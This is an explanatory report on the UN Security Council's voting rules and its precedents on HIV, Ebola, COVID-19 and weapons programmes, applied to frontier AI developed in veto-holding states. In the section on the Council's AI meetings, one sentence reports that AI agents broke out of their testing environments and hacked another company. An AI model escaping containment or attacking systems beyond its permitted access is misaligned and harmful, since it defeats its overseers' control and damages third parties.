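# The Security Council veto and frontier AI built by the permanent members

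## How the Security Council decides and who builds frontier AI

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and, under the UN Charter, primary responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are its permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Any permanent member can veto a non-procedural decision by voting against it.

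Since 2000 the Council has dealt with HIV/AIDS, Ebola and the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as matters of security. In most of those cases the states concerned had no veto. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes mainly from companies in the United States and China. Each of those governments can veto any binding measure against its own developers. The Council's remaining options depend on the details of its voting rule and on the difference between discussing a subject and making decisions about it.

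### The voting rule

Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, in *Chapter V*, sets the Security Council's voting rules. Each member has one vote, and a decision needs nine votes in favour. Unless the decision is procedural, those nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members".

If fourteen Council members vote for a draft resolution imposing sanctions and one permanent member votes against it, the draft fails, even though it has five more votes than it needs. If the lone opponent were an elected member, it would pass.

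A draft resolution passes with nine votes in favour and six abstentions, even if all five permanent members abstain, because the votes of nine of the ten elected members are enough. The Council has long accepted that a permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, although the phrase "concurring votes" reads as though each permanent member had to vote yes. The International Court of Justice accepted that practice in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. In January 2020, only one permanent member voted for Resolution 2504, on aid deliveries into Syria, and the other four abstained, according to the website of The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a handbook by Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws. Four permanent members had not abstained together on a successful draft since 1973. A permanent member that dislikes a text on AI can therefore veto it, or abstain and let it through without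 endorsing it.

The veto does not apply to procedural questions, which pass with nine votes even if all five permanent members vote against. The American, British and Soviet delegations agreed this at Yalta in February 1945, so that none of the great powers could prevent the Council from debating a subject. On 11 December 2017, China called for a procedural vote to try to stop a discussion of human rights in North Korea. The motion to hold the discussion passed for the fourth year running, according to *In Hindsight* (2018) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Likewise, neither the United States nor China could stop the Council from discussing AI if nine members voted to do so.

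Members disagreed in the Council's early years about which questions were procedural and which were substantive, and in April 1949 the General Assembly recommended a list of questions that the Council should treat as procedural, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains. Sanctions, inspections and orders to a government could never plausibly have counted as procedural.

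A negative vote by a permanent member is a veto only if it changes the result. In December 2014 the United States and Australia voted against a draft on Palestinian statehood and five members abstained. The draft received eight votes, one short of the minimum, so it would have failed anyway, and *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* does not count the American vote as a veto. On 28 February 2019 an American draft on Venezuela received exactly the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China vetoed it. In *As seen with Venezuela*, Sievers and Daws (2019) use the case to illustrate how members increasingly bring drafts to a vote, knowing that they will fail, to display their differences.

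Article 27 also contains a narrow rule against judging one's own case. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, or under a provision on settlement through regional bodies. It does not have to abstain under Chapter VII, which lets the Council impose sanctions or authorise force without the target's consent. The United States could therefore veto Chapter VII measures against an American AI company, and China could veto measures against a Chinese one.

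Smaller states objected to this arrangement from the start. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, where fifty governments negotiated the Charter, the Australian delegate H. V. Evatt pushed to restrict the veto further. He lost by twenty votes to ten, because delegations feared that the conference would collapse if they refused the great powers a strong veto. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Security Council*, changing the rule now would take a Charter amendment, which the permanent members would have to approve.

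### What a successful vote allows

Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, members give the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. Together, the articles allow a council of fifteen governments to bind every UN member, including those that have no seat and those that voted against. The General Assembly has no comparable power and can only discuss questions of peace and security and make recommendations.

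To use its strongest powers, the Council first determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then recommend a course of action or decide on measures. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council decides case by case, in votes that any permanent member can veto. How AI bears on such a finding is still largely unexplored. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists this among five practical gaps in the Council's handling of AI.

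Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. It lists interrupting economic relations, transport and communications, and breaking diplomatic ties, but the list is open-ended, and in practice the Council has added asset freezes and travel bans. The article would be broad enough for the Council to ban sales of advanced chips to a particular state, or to require all states to deny computing services to a named company. If the Council considers that measures under Article 41 would be inadequate, or have proved so, Article 42 allows it to take military action by air, sea or land. The Council has no army of its own and in practice authorises willing states to act.

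Article 2(7) limits these powers by barring the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". On most readings, licensing a company, setting safety rules for its products and inspecting its premises look like domestic matters. The article exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. To override a government's authority over an AI developer on its own soil, the Council would therefore have to find a threat to the peace and then decide on measures, and a permanent member can veto either step.

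A permanent member keeps the protection of Article 2(7) for as long as it is willing to vote no, while a state without a veto loses it once nine members vote for enforcement and no permanent member objects.

### Talking, stating and deciding

News reports often fail to distinguish between the different things the Council does, the most common of which is holding meetings. In a briefing, invited speakers address the members, who then respond. In an open debate, states outside the Council can also speak. Members can also meet informally, chiefly in "Arria-formula" meetings, which one or more of them convene outside the Council's formal proceedings. Attending or speaking at any of these meetings creates no obligations.

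The Council's president, whose office rotates monthly, issues presidential statements on behalf of the whole Council. All fifteen members must agree to a statement, so an elected member can block one as easily as China or the United States can. A statement records the Council's common position and generally creates no legal duty.

The Council votes on texts called resolutions, not all of which are binding. To tell whether one is, lawyers look first at its verbs. Where the Council "urges" or "encourages" states to do something, it is usually recommending; where it "decides" that they shall do it, Article 25 applies. The International Court of Justice held in the same Namibia opinion that the duty to comply extends beyond Chapter VII measures, and that whether a resolution is binding depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it and the Charter articles it invokes. A single resolution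 can contain both recommendations and decisions. One on AI might encourage governments to test frontier models and, in the next paragraph, decide that they must report serious accidents. Only the second paragraph would be binding, but a permanent member could veto the whole resolution over either one, because the veto covers recommendations on matters of substance as well as binding decisions.

Groups of members also issue statements separately from the Council. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security, which committed only those four members. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, noted that the statement took no direct position on how to govern AI.

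### Who builds frontier AI

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) uses "frontier" for the most advanced AI models currently available, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. The fuller definition also includes the word "general-purpose", which excludes a program that only steers a drone or reads X-rays, however well it works. A frontier model can write software, explain a biology paper and operate other programs, and the security concern comes largely from that breadth.

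Companies build most frontier AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI developer Anthropic, told the Council in July 2023 that private firms had the computers, data and capital for the work and would probably continue to define its direction. In the same debate, recorded in the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres said that the private sector's leading role in AI had few parallels in other strategic technologies. The Council's decisions bind states, so an order about a company's models would normally go to the government with authority over the company, and that government would have to enforce it.

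The United States has the largest group of leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. China has the second largest, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, an account of the Council's meeting in September 2026, describes the two countries as the dominant players in AI development. The executives who briefed the Council at that meeting came from three companies based in the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. This is weak evidence about the industry, because the country presiding over the Council has a large say in who speaks.

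The other three permanent members have much less. Google DeepMind, one of the world's most important AI laboratories, is based in London, but the US government has considerable influence over its American parent company. France has Mistral AI, an independent developer in Paris. In Russia, Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber build language models, chiefly for Russian speakers, but neither is a serious contender for the lead.

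How far China trails the United States is disputed, and politicians' statements about it deserve caution. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot", but gave no figure. Analysts usually measure the gap by the difference in scores on a common test or by the number of months Chinese developers need to match an American result. These measures can diverge, because a small difference in scores may take a long time to close, while a single release can eliminate a large one. China's veto has the same force regardless of the size of the gap.

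Some developers are based in countries without a veto. Cohere is in Toronto, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon models, and Naver and LG build large models in South Korea. None of them leads the field, but the Council could in principle impose measures on Canada, the United Arab Emirates or South Korea over that country's objections, provided that no permanent member vetoed the measures.

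Two of the five permanent members, the United States and China, host most frontier AI developers. Russia hosts almost none but could still veto a measure that both countries wanted.

### What the Council has done on AI so far

The Security Council held its first debate on AI only on 18 July 2023, according to Guterres. The British presidency convened it under "Maintenance of international peace and security", a broad agenda item used for many thematic discussions, and the members adopted the agenda without a recorded vote. South Korea used the same item in September 2025 for a session chaired by its president, Lee Jae Myung, which Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) previewed. France used it a year later, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), and Latvia did so in November 2026.

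AI has no standing item of its own on the Council's agenda. In *Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation argues that a new item or a dedicated subsidiary body would need more agreement among the permanent members than currently exists. For the agenda item, at least, the obstacle is political, because adding an item is a procedural decision that any nine members can approve.

The early meetings covered subjects from disinformation to the use of AI in peacekeeping. On 23 September 2026, the French presidency narrowed the subject with what was, according to the Center on International Cooperation, the first Council meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control over them. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario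 Amodei of Anthropic spoke at the meeting, and the American and Chinese representatives disagreed about how much international governance the technology needs.

The chronology below mainly uses Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) for the years up to 2025. For the two events of November 2026, it uses Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a republished UN News report, and ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

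| Date | Event | Convened by | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Briefing on AI's opportunities and risks | United Kingdom | Meeting record |
| December 2023 | Arria-formula meeting on hate speech and disinformation | Albania, United Arab Emirates | None binding (informal) |
| 21 October 2024 | Statement on science, technology and innovation | Switzerland (author) | Presidential statement |
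| 19 December 2024 | High-level briefing on AI | United States | Meeting record |
| 4 April 2025 | Arria-formula meeting on safe and trustworthy AI | Greece, France, South Korea | None binding (informal) |
| 24 September 2025 | High-level open debate on AI | South Korea | Meeting record |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue on AI in conflict prevention and resolution | Council members | None binding (informal) |
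| 23 September 2026 | Ministerial briefing on frontier AI risk | France | Meeting record |
| 18 November 2026 | First meeting of an informal expert group on technology | Latvia, Greece | None binding (informal) |
| 24 November 2026 | Open debate on conflict resolution and technological change | Latvia | Meeting record |

The presidential statement of October 2024, on science and technology in general, is the only text here that all fifteen members endorsed. In it they agreed to consider scientific advances more systematically, particularly where these affect peace and security. It contains no rules for AI developers or the governments that oversee them.

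The evidence suggests that the Council has adopted no resolution on frontier AI as such. In August 2025, Security Council Report listed only that presidential statement and the records of two meetings as the Council's documents on AI. A year later, the Center on International Cooperation wrote that the Council had debated AI repeatedly and issued statements, but the Center mentioned no resolution. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* that the meeting of 23 September 2026 ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development. Before Latvia's presidency began, its ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, told reporters that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.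 Accounts of the November debate report no decision.

No draft resolution on frontier AI appears to have reached a vote, so no permanent member has yet had to veto one. The United States and China have both let the Council's meetings on AI go ahead, and each has presided over or spoken at them. These meetings don't commit anyone to anything, so attendance is a poor guide to how either country would vote on a binding resolution.

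## HIV, Ebola and COVID-19 at the Council

The Council has a longer record on disease than on AI. Between 2000 and 2021 it unanimously adopted six resolutions devoted to HIV, Ebola and COVID-19. An epidemic, like an AI accident, can begin in one country and harm others without any government intending it. HIV and Ebola did the most damage in countries without a veto. COVID-19 first appeared in China, a permanent member, so it is the closest of the three to the case of AI built by permanent members.

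### HIV and the UN's own peacekeepers

On 10 January 2000 the Council held an open debate on AIDS and its effect on peace and security in Africa. The United States, which held the presidency that month, had pushed for the debate. It was the Council's first meeting of the new millennium, and participants hailed it as a precedent, according to Security Council Report's *October 2014 Monthly Forecast* (2014). Six months later the Council adopted Resolution 1308.

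By then HIV was a worldwide epidemic. Sub-Saharan Africa had by far the most cases, but all five permanent members had cases too. The Council concentrated on UN peacekeepers, who could catch HIV on a mission or carry it there, and so avoided the question of what any country should do about its own population. This focus was politically safe because the Council itself creates most peacekeeping operations, governments volunteer the troops, and the host country normally agrees to receive them.

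In the preamble to Resolution 1308, the UN Security Council (2000) stated that the HIV/AIDS pandemic, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". This wording falls well short of finding a threat to the peace. The Council asked the Secretary-General to do more to train peacekeepers in prevention. It also encouraged "interested" governments, without obliging them, to consider long-term programmes of education, voluntary and confidential testing, and treatment for the personnel they sent abroad.

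Resolution 1983, which the Council adopted on 7 June 2011 under Gabon's presidency, was broader than its predecessor. Members encouraged peacekeeping missions to include HIV prevention, treatment and care in their work with local people, for example when they disarmed former fighters or helped to reform an army. They also linked the epidemic to sexual violence in war. Neither resolution imposed sanctions or gave UN staff access to a country without its consent. The Council's response to HIV shows that it will treat a disease as part of its work, but did not test whether it could make a government act on one.

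### Ebola in West Africa

Guinea had its first confirmed cases of the West African Ebola outbreak on 22 March 2014, and the virus soon reached Liberia and Sierra Leone. The Council issued a press statement in July. On 29 August the presidents of the three countries wrote to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asking for urgent international intervention and a UN resolution. Other governments had restricted travel, and companies had suspended flights and shipping. The presidents described the result as "virtual economic sanctions and trade embargos" (quoted in Security Council Report, *Security Council Meeting and Resolution on Ebola Crisis*, 2014).

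The Council responded within three weeks. On 18 September all fifteen members voted for Resolution 2177 (voting record in UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 2177 (2014)*, 2014). They determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak constituted "a threat to international peace and security". This was much stronger than the wording on HIV, and Article 39 of the Charter uses the same verb, "determine".

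The Council did not follow this finding with Chapter VII measures. The resolution's main verbs are "encourages", "calls on" and "urges", as shown in the full text in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). The Council encouraged the three governments to speed up diagnosis, isolation and treatment. It urged other states to send medical staff, called for field hospitals and laboratories, and "decided" only to keep the matter under consideration.

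The resolution directed much of its pressure at countries other than the three at the centre of the outbreak. The Council called on states to lift general travel and border restrictions, and on airlines and shipping companies to maintain their links with the region. The presidents of those three countries had wanted this kind of help, and their foreign ministers came to New York and welcomed it. The states that had closed their borders had more reason to object, but the resolution did not oblige them to reopen.

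Sources differ slightly on how many countries co-sponsored the text. The American representative told the meeting there were 130, while Scrip's *Ebola*, an article in a pharmaceutical trade publication, gives 134. Governments that signed late may account for the difference. Both sources describe the number as the highest for any Council resolution, and either figure is about two thirds of the UN's members. Co-sponsorship has no legal effect, but it is a fair measure of how little opposition there was.

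The main operational response came from outside the Council. In the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 17 September 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014), Ban told the Council and the General Assembly that he would establish the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, or UNMEER, to bring the UN agencies' work under one command. The Assembly unanimously welcomed the plan on 19 September in Resolution 69/1, the UN General Assembly's *Measures to contain and combat the recent Ebola outbreak in West Africa* (2014). No country has a veto in the Assembly, so no permanent member could have blocked the mission alone, as it could a peacekeeping force.

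UNMEER depended on its host governments. Ban wrote that they had "asked for our help", and the first of the mission's six guiding principles was to reinforce government leadership. It would expand into other countries only if their governments requested it. When Ebola reached Mali, UNMEER opened an office there at the president's request, according to a progress letter from the United Nations (2015).

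The same letter gave a total of 20,206 confirmed, probable and suspected cases by the end of 2014. Britain was among the countries with a case, but the Council proposed no measures for it. The outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000 people, according to *Mission to Stop Ebola* (2017), an assessment of UNMEER by the International Peace Institute, a research institute in New York. The institute asked whether the mission had been necessary, and found that the organisations already on the ground had lacked the staff, training and resources to contain the disease. UNMEER closed in July 2015. For AI, its example mainly shows how much the UN can do without a binding Council decision when the governments concerned want its help, but it offers no method for dealing with governments that don't.

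### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

In August 2018 the Congolese government declared an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, an eastern province where armed groups had been fighting for years. The government was working with the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, and a large UN peacekeeping force was already in the country. Violence was the main obstacle to the response. Armed groups attacked towns where health workers were trying to trace and vaccinate people, and some residents attacked the response themselves because they distrusted it.

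On 30 October 2018 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2439. It condemned the attacks, demanded that all parties to the conflict give medical and humanitarian workers safe access, and supported the government-led response. It imposed no new sanctions. The Council did not repeat its 2014 finding that Ebola itself was a threat to international peace and security, although it had long treated the conflict in eastern Congo as a threat to regional peace.

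In this case the Council made demands of armed groups that had not consented, in a country whose government had. The demands had limited effect, and attacks on health workers continued. Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Health Crises* lists a presidential statement that the Council issued in August 2019 on the need for international cooperation against the outbreak. The epidemic ended in June 2020, after nearly 2,300 deaths.

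### The deadlock over COVID-19

The WHO declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, after counting 118,000 cases in 114 countries. China, where doctors had first identified the disease, held the Council's presidency that month. The UN's headquarters closed to most staff on 16 March, and members spent much of the rest of the month working out how to meet by video, so logistics as well as politics contributed to the Council's early silence.

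On 18 March Estonia proposed a press statement, a short text that needs the agreement of all fifteen members. China and South Africa questioned whether the pandemic had anything to do with international peace and security, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020). At about the same time, French President Emmanuel Macron began talks among the five permanent members on a resolution. The talks soon stalled because the United States wanted the text to link the virus explicitly to China, and the two countries disagreed about how to describe the early response.

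On 23 March, Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire so that countries at war could fight the virus. Tunisia drafted a Council resolution endorsing the appeal and took it to the other elected members. The General Assembly acted before the Council, adopting its own resolution on solidarity against the pandemic on 2 April. That resolution had 188 co-sponsors and acknowledged the WHO's "crucial role" (Security Council Report, *Pandemics and Security*, 2020).

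The Council's elected members disagreed among themselves about sanctions. South Africa wanted the text to encourage easing economic sanctions that hampered the response. European members expected the United States to refuse and worried about the European Union's own sanctions. Meanwhile, by about the second week of April, France had persuaded China and the United States to call the virus COVID-19. It had also satisfied Russia and the United States that a ceasefire would not cover counter-terrorism operations.

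On 14 April President Donald Trump announced that the United States would suspend its funding of the WHO, which he accused of mishandling the outbreak. From then on the American delegation opposed any mention of the organisation in the resolution, while China insisted on one. France and Tunisia merged their drafts and presented the combined text on 23 April. The United States offered to drop all its other requests, including wording on "transparency" that seemed aimed at China, if the resolution did not mention the WHO.

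On 7 May France and Tunisia put a compromise text under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. They had replaced the WHO's name with "specialized health agencies" and believed that Washington would accept the text, but the United States objected. IPS's *US Pulls the Plug on a UN Global Cease-Fire Resolution* (2020) reported the following week that the moment for a resolution might have passed and that the existing ceasefires were losing momentum.

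In late June, France and Tunisia resolved the dispute by proposing that the Council state it had "considered" the General Assembly's resolution of 2 April, which praised the WHO. This allowed the Council's text to refer to the WHO without naming it. The United States agreed, followed by China, and Resolution 2532 passed unanimously on 1 July, a hundred days after Guterres's appeal.

### What the COVID-19 resolutions contained

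In its strongest wording, Resolution 2532 demanded "a general and immediate cessation of hostilities" in all situations on the Council's agenda (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council*, 2020). The Council also called for humanitarian pauses of at least 90 days, and exempted operations against Islamic State, al-Qaeda and other groups it had designated as terrorist.

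The resolution does not mention China, the WHO, the origin of the virus or how any government had handled the first cases. It does not require states to report outbreaks promptly or to admit investigators. It also omits Guterres's suggestion that governments should waive sanctions that obstructed the medical response. Negri, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532*, describes the bargain behind these omissions. The United States would not endorse the WHO even indirectly, and China rejected an American proposal to refer openly to states' commitments to transparency and accountability.

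The Council also used weaker wording for COVID-19 than it had for Ebola. It considered the pandemic "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security", which is closer to the Charter's language on peaceful settlement of disputes than to Article 39. In a legal analysis of the resolution, Pobjie (2021) argues that the Council does not need to find a "threat to the peace" to deal with pandemics or climate change, because its general responsibility for international peace and security under Article 24 is broad enough. If she is right, the weaker wording did not put COVID-19 outside the Council's remit. But it gave the Council no basis for enforcement inside a country that objected.

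The ceasefire call was most successful before the Council endorsed it. Armed groups in several countries responded to Guterres in the spring, and more than a hundred governments backed him. Even then, it was hard to know how much credit he deserved. Gowan, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, noted that armed groups in Thailand, for instance, announced ceasefires because of the virus without mentioning the UN. By July many of those who had responded had lost interest, and the International Crisis Group called the resolution "a dead letter". In February 2021 even the Council's members expressed concern that their demand "was not fully heeded", according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 26 February 2021 from the President of the Security Council* (2021).

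That text was Resolution 2565, which Britain drafted after the first vaccines became available. In it, the Council again demanded a ceasefire, as well as humanitarian pauses so that medical workers could vaccinate people in war zones. The resolution named the WHO several times and commended its "key leadership role". It had 115 sponsors, including all five permanent members. The National's *UN-backed ceasefire call aims to bring Covid-19 vaccines to war zones* called the resolution a breakthrough but warned that it would be difficult to carry out.

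### Great-power rivalry and the place of origin

Some evidence suggests that the Council deadlocked in 2020 partly because the outbreak began in China, a permanent member that could block any text that reflected badly on it. In March, China doubted that the subject belonged in the Council at all. The first talks among the permanent members stalled over where the virus came from, and China resisted language on transparency. *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, a commentary in the European Society of International Law's ESIL Reflections, attributes the long wait partly to the argument over the virus's source and name.

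The sequence of events fits better with a quarrel between two rivals. The dispute over the name had ended by mid-April, but the resolution took another eleven weeks. For most of that time the argument was about the WHO, and the United States rejected the compromise in May. By then China had no obvious need to protect itself from the draft, because nothing in it applied to Chinese territory.

The events of early 2021 also support this explanation, because the American administration had changed while the pandemic's place of origin was the same. At the Council's first briefing on the pandemic after Joe Biden took office, American diplomats were much more conciliatory and stressed the WHO's central role, according to Security Council Report (2021). A month later, the Council adopted Resolution 2565 after two weeks of negotiations. The comparison is imperfect because vaccines now existed, which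 gave members a practical task to agree on. The resolution also did not address how China had handled the outbreak, so it did not test what China would accept on that subject.

Rivalry between the United States and China therefore explains most of the delay. The virus's place of origin explains what they argued about in the first weeks, and probably why neither resolution mentioned the first cases. Other disputes, especially over sanctions, added to the delay. Neither country cast a veto. The sponsors wanted a text that both would accept, so either could delay it by refusing in private. For frontier AI, rivalry and place of origin would be even harder to separate as explanations, because the leading developers are in the same two countries.

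### What the health cases can show about consent

All six resolutions passed by fifteen votes to none. They differed in who wanted them and what the Council found, but none contained binding measures against a government.

| Resolution | Where the threat arose | Who pressed for action | The Council's finding | What it required | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1308 (2000), HIV | Worldwide, worst in sub-Saharan Africa | United States | "May pose a risk to stability and security" | Nothing binding on governments; encouraged training and voluntary testing of peacekeepers | A second HIV resolution in 2011 |
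| 1983 (2011), HIV | Worldwide | Gabon | No finding of a threat to the peace | Nothing binding on governments; encouraged HIV programmes in peacekeeping missions | More HIV work within missions |
| 2177 (2014), Ebola | Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone | The presidents of the three countries | "A threat to international peace and security" | Nothing binding; called for aid and open borders | UNMEER, through the Secretary-General and the General Assembly |
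| 2439 (2018), Ebola | Democratic Republic of the Congo | Council members, in support of a government-led response | No separate finding that Ebola was a threat to the peace | Demanded that armed groups and other parties allow safe medical access | Attacks continued; the outbreak ended in June 2020 |
| 2532 (2020), COVID-19 | First identified in China | Guterres, France and Tunisia | "Likely to endanger" peace and security | Demanded ceasefires; nothing specific to China | Little effect on the fighting |
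| 2565 (2021), COVID-19 | First identified in China | United Kingdom | "Likely to endanger" peace and security | Demanded ceasefires and pauses for vaccination | Further Council meetings on vaccine access |

Consent was clearest in West Africa, where three presidents asked in writing for help and the UN organized its mission around their governments. The Congolese government also wanted international help. Consent was hardly an issue with HIV, because the Council asked for nothing on any country's territory beyond the work of missions already there.

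Neither of the two COVID-19 resolutions provided for international action in China, so China's votes for them should not count as consent to such action. In January 2021, a team of experts convened by the WHO went to Wuhan to study the origins of the virus. The WHO had negotiated the terms of the visit with the Chinese government, and the Council was not involved.

These cases don't prove that the veto protected China. The Council imposed no binding measures over Ebola on Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, though none of them had a veto. The Council may simply be reluctant to coerce governments over disease. China would very probably have vetoed an order to admit inspectors to Wuhan, but no such draft appears to have reached a vote.

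The Ebola cases also can't show whether consent or the lack of a veto mattered more, because the governments concerned agreed to international action and had no veto. Separating the two factors requires a case in which a government without a veto refused consent, as North Korea and Iran did when the Council imposed sanctions on them over their nuclear programmes.

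## Nonproliferation at the Council: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria

The Council has gone much further against weapons programmes than it ever did over disease. It ordered Iraq to disarm in 1991, required Syria to give up its chemical weapons in 2013, and imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran. None of the four governments had a veto, but North Korea refused to comply anyway. Iraq consented after losing a war, and Syria did so under threat of American air strikes. Iran refused for nine years before consenting in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions.

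Most of the inspectors came from two specialised organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague does similar work on chemical weapons. Neither can impose sanctions like the Council's, but the IAEA's board can report a government to the Council, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains in its comparison of arms-control agreements.

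### Iraq's consent after defeat

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition authorised by the Council drove Iraqi forces out in February 1991. On 3 April the Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in Resolution 687. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that twelve members voted for it, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The newspaper called the resolution the longest and most complex in the Council's history.

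The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to accept the destruction of all its chemical and biological weapons and of ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq also had to give up any nuclear weapons programme and declare its stocks and sites within fifteen days. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear ones. The trade embargo of August 1990 would largely stay in place until Iraq complied.

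The ceasefire would take formal effect only when Iraq notified the UN that it accepted these terms. Iraq's ambassador called the text "a very bad resolution" that infringed his country's sovereignty, and he did not know whether his government would agree to it. Three days later, with coalition troops still holding part of southern Iraq, the government accepted the terms but protested that it had no choice.

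UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of 48 long-range missiles and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraqi officials also hid a great deal. In September 1991 they held inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after the team found documents on a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995.

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. A successor body resumed inspections in November 2002, when Iraq was under threat of invasion, and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 without new authorisation from the Council. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Coerced into consenting, Iraq had thus carried out most of the disarmament that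 the Council wanted, but after years of concealment it could not convince Washington that it had done so.

### Syria's bargain over chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a district outside Damascus. The United States threatened to strike Syrian government forces. Russia, the government's main ally, then negotiated a deal with the United States under which Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its stockpile, and the strikes would not go ahead.

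The Council made the arrangement binding on 27 September in the unanimously adopted Resolution 2118. It decided that Syria must not use, produce or keep chemical weapons and must give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access. A joint OPCW-UN mission supervised the disarmament. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and shipped out the last of them in June 2014. Facilities abroad and an American ship in the Mediterranean destroyed most of them, and the destruction was complete by January 2016.

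In Resolution 2118 the Council also promised to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke its obligations, but that would take another resolution, which Russia could veto. The OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration as complete, and chemical attacks continued, so in 2015 the Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to name those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for attacks with mustard agent. In October 2017 it also blamed the government for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun that April.

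By then Russia was using its veto to protect the Syrian government, and the Council never imposed the measures it had promised. The OPCW's members, none of which has a veto there, later suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, as Wasil and colleagues note. Inspectors got much better cooperation only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government took over.

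### Iran's refusal and the deal of 2015

In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had breached its obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006.

In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, the process that makes fuel for power stations and, if taken far enough, material for bombs. Iran claimed a right to enrich for peaceful purposes and continued. The Council responded with four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010. It banned supplies for nuclear and missile work, froze assets, banned Iran's arms exports and prohibited most sales of heavy weapons to it. Brazil and Turkey voted against the last round, Resolution 1929, but as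 elected members they had no veto.

Throughout these years Iran refused the Council's central demand and some of the wider access that the IAEA wanted, but it continued to let inspectors visit its declared plants. Meanwhile, its enrichment programme grew from a single group of 164 centrifuges in early 2006 to about 19,000 installed centrifuges by the time of the deal.

Iran reached that deal in July 2015 with the five permanent members and Germany, and the Council endorsed it unanimously in Resolution 2231. Iran agreed to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges and give the IAEA much wider access. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the Council ended its earlier sanctions in January 2016 but kept limits on arms sales for up to five years and on missile supplies for up to eight. The resolution also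 contained a "reverse veto", by which the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to stop them.

Both sides had compromised. The Council had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, but it accepted a limit instead. American and European restrictions on Iran's oil sales and banks probably put more pressure on the government than the Council's measures did, although the Council's resolutions made it easier for other countries to comply with those restrictions.

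The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. The Trump administration complained that the terms did too little about Iran's nuclear programme and nothing about its missiles or its part in regional conflicts. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran initially kept its commitments but reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. The United States had damaged an agreement that the whole Council had endorsed, and as a permanent member it could veto any binding response.

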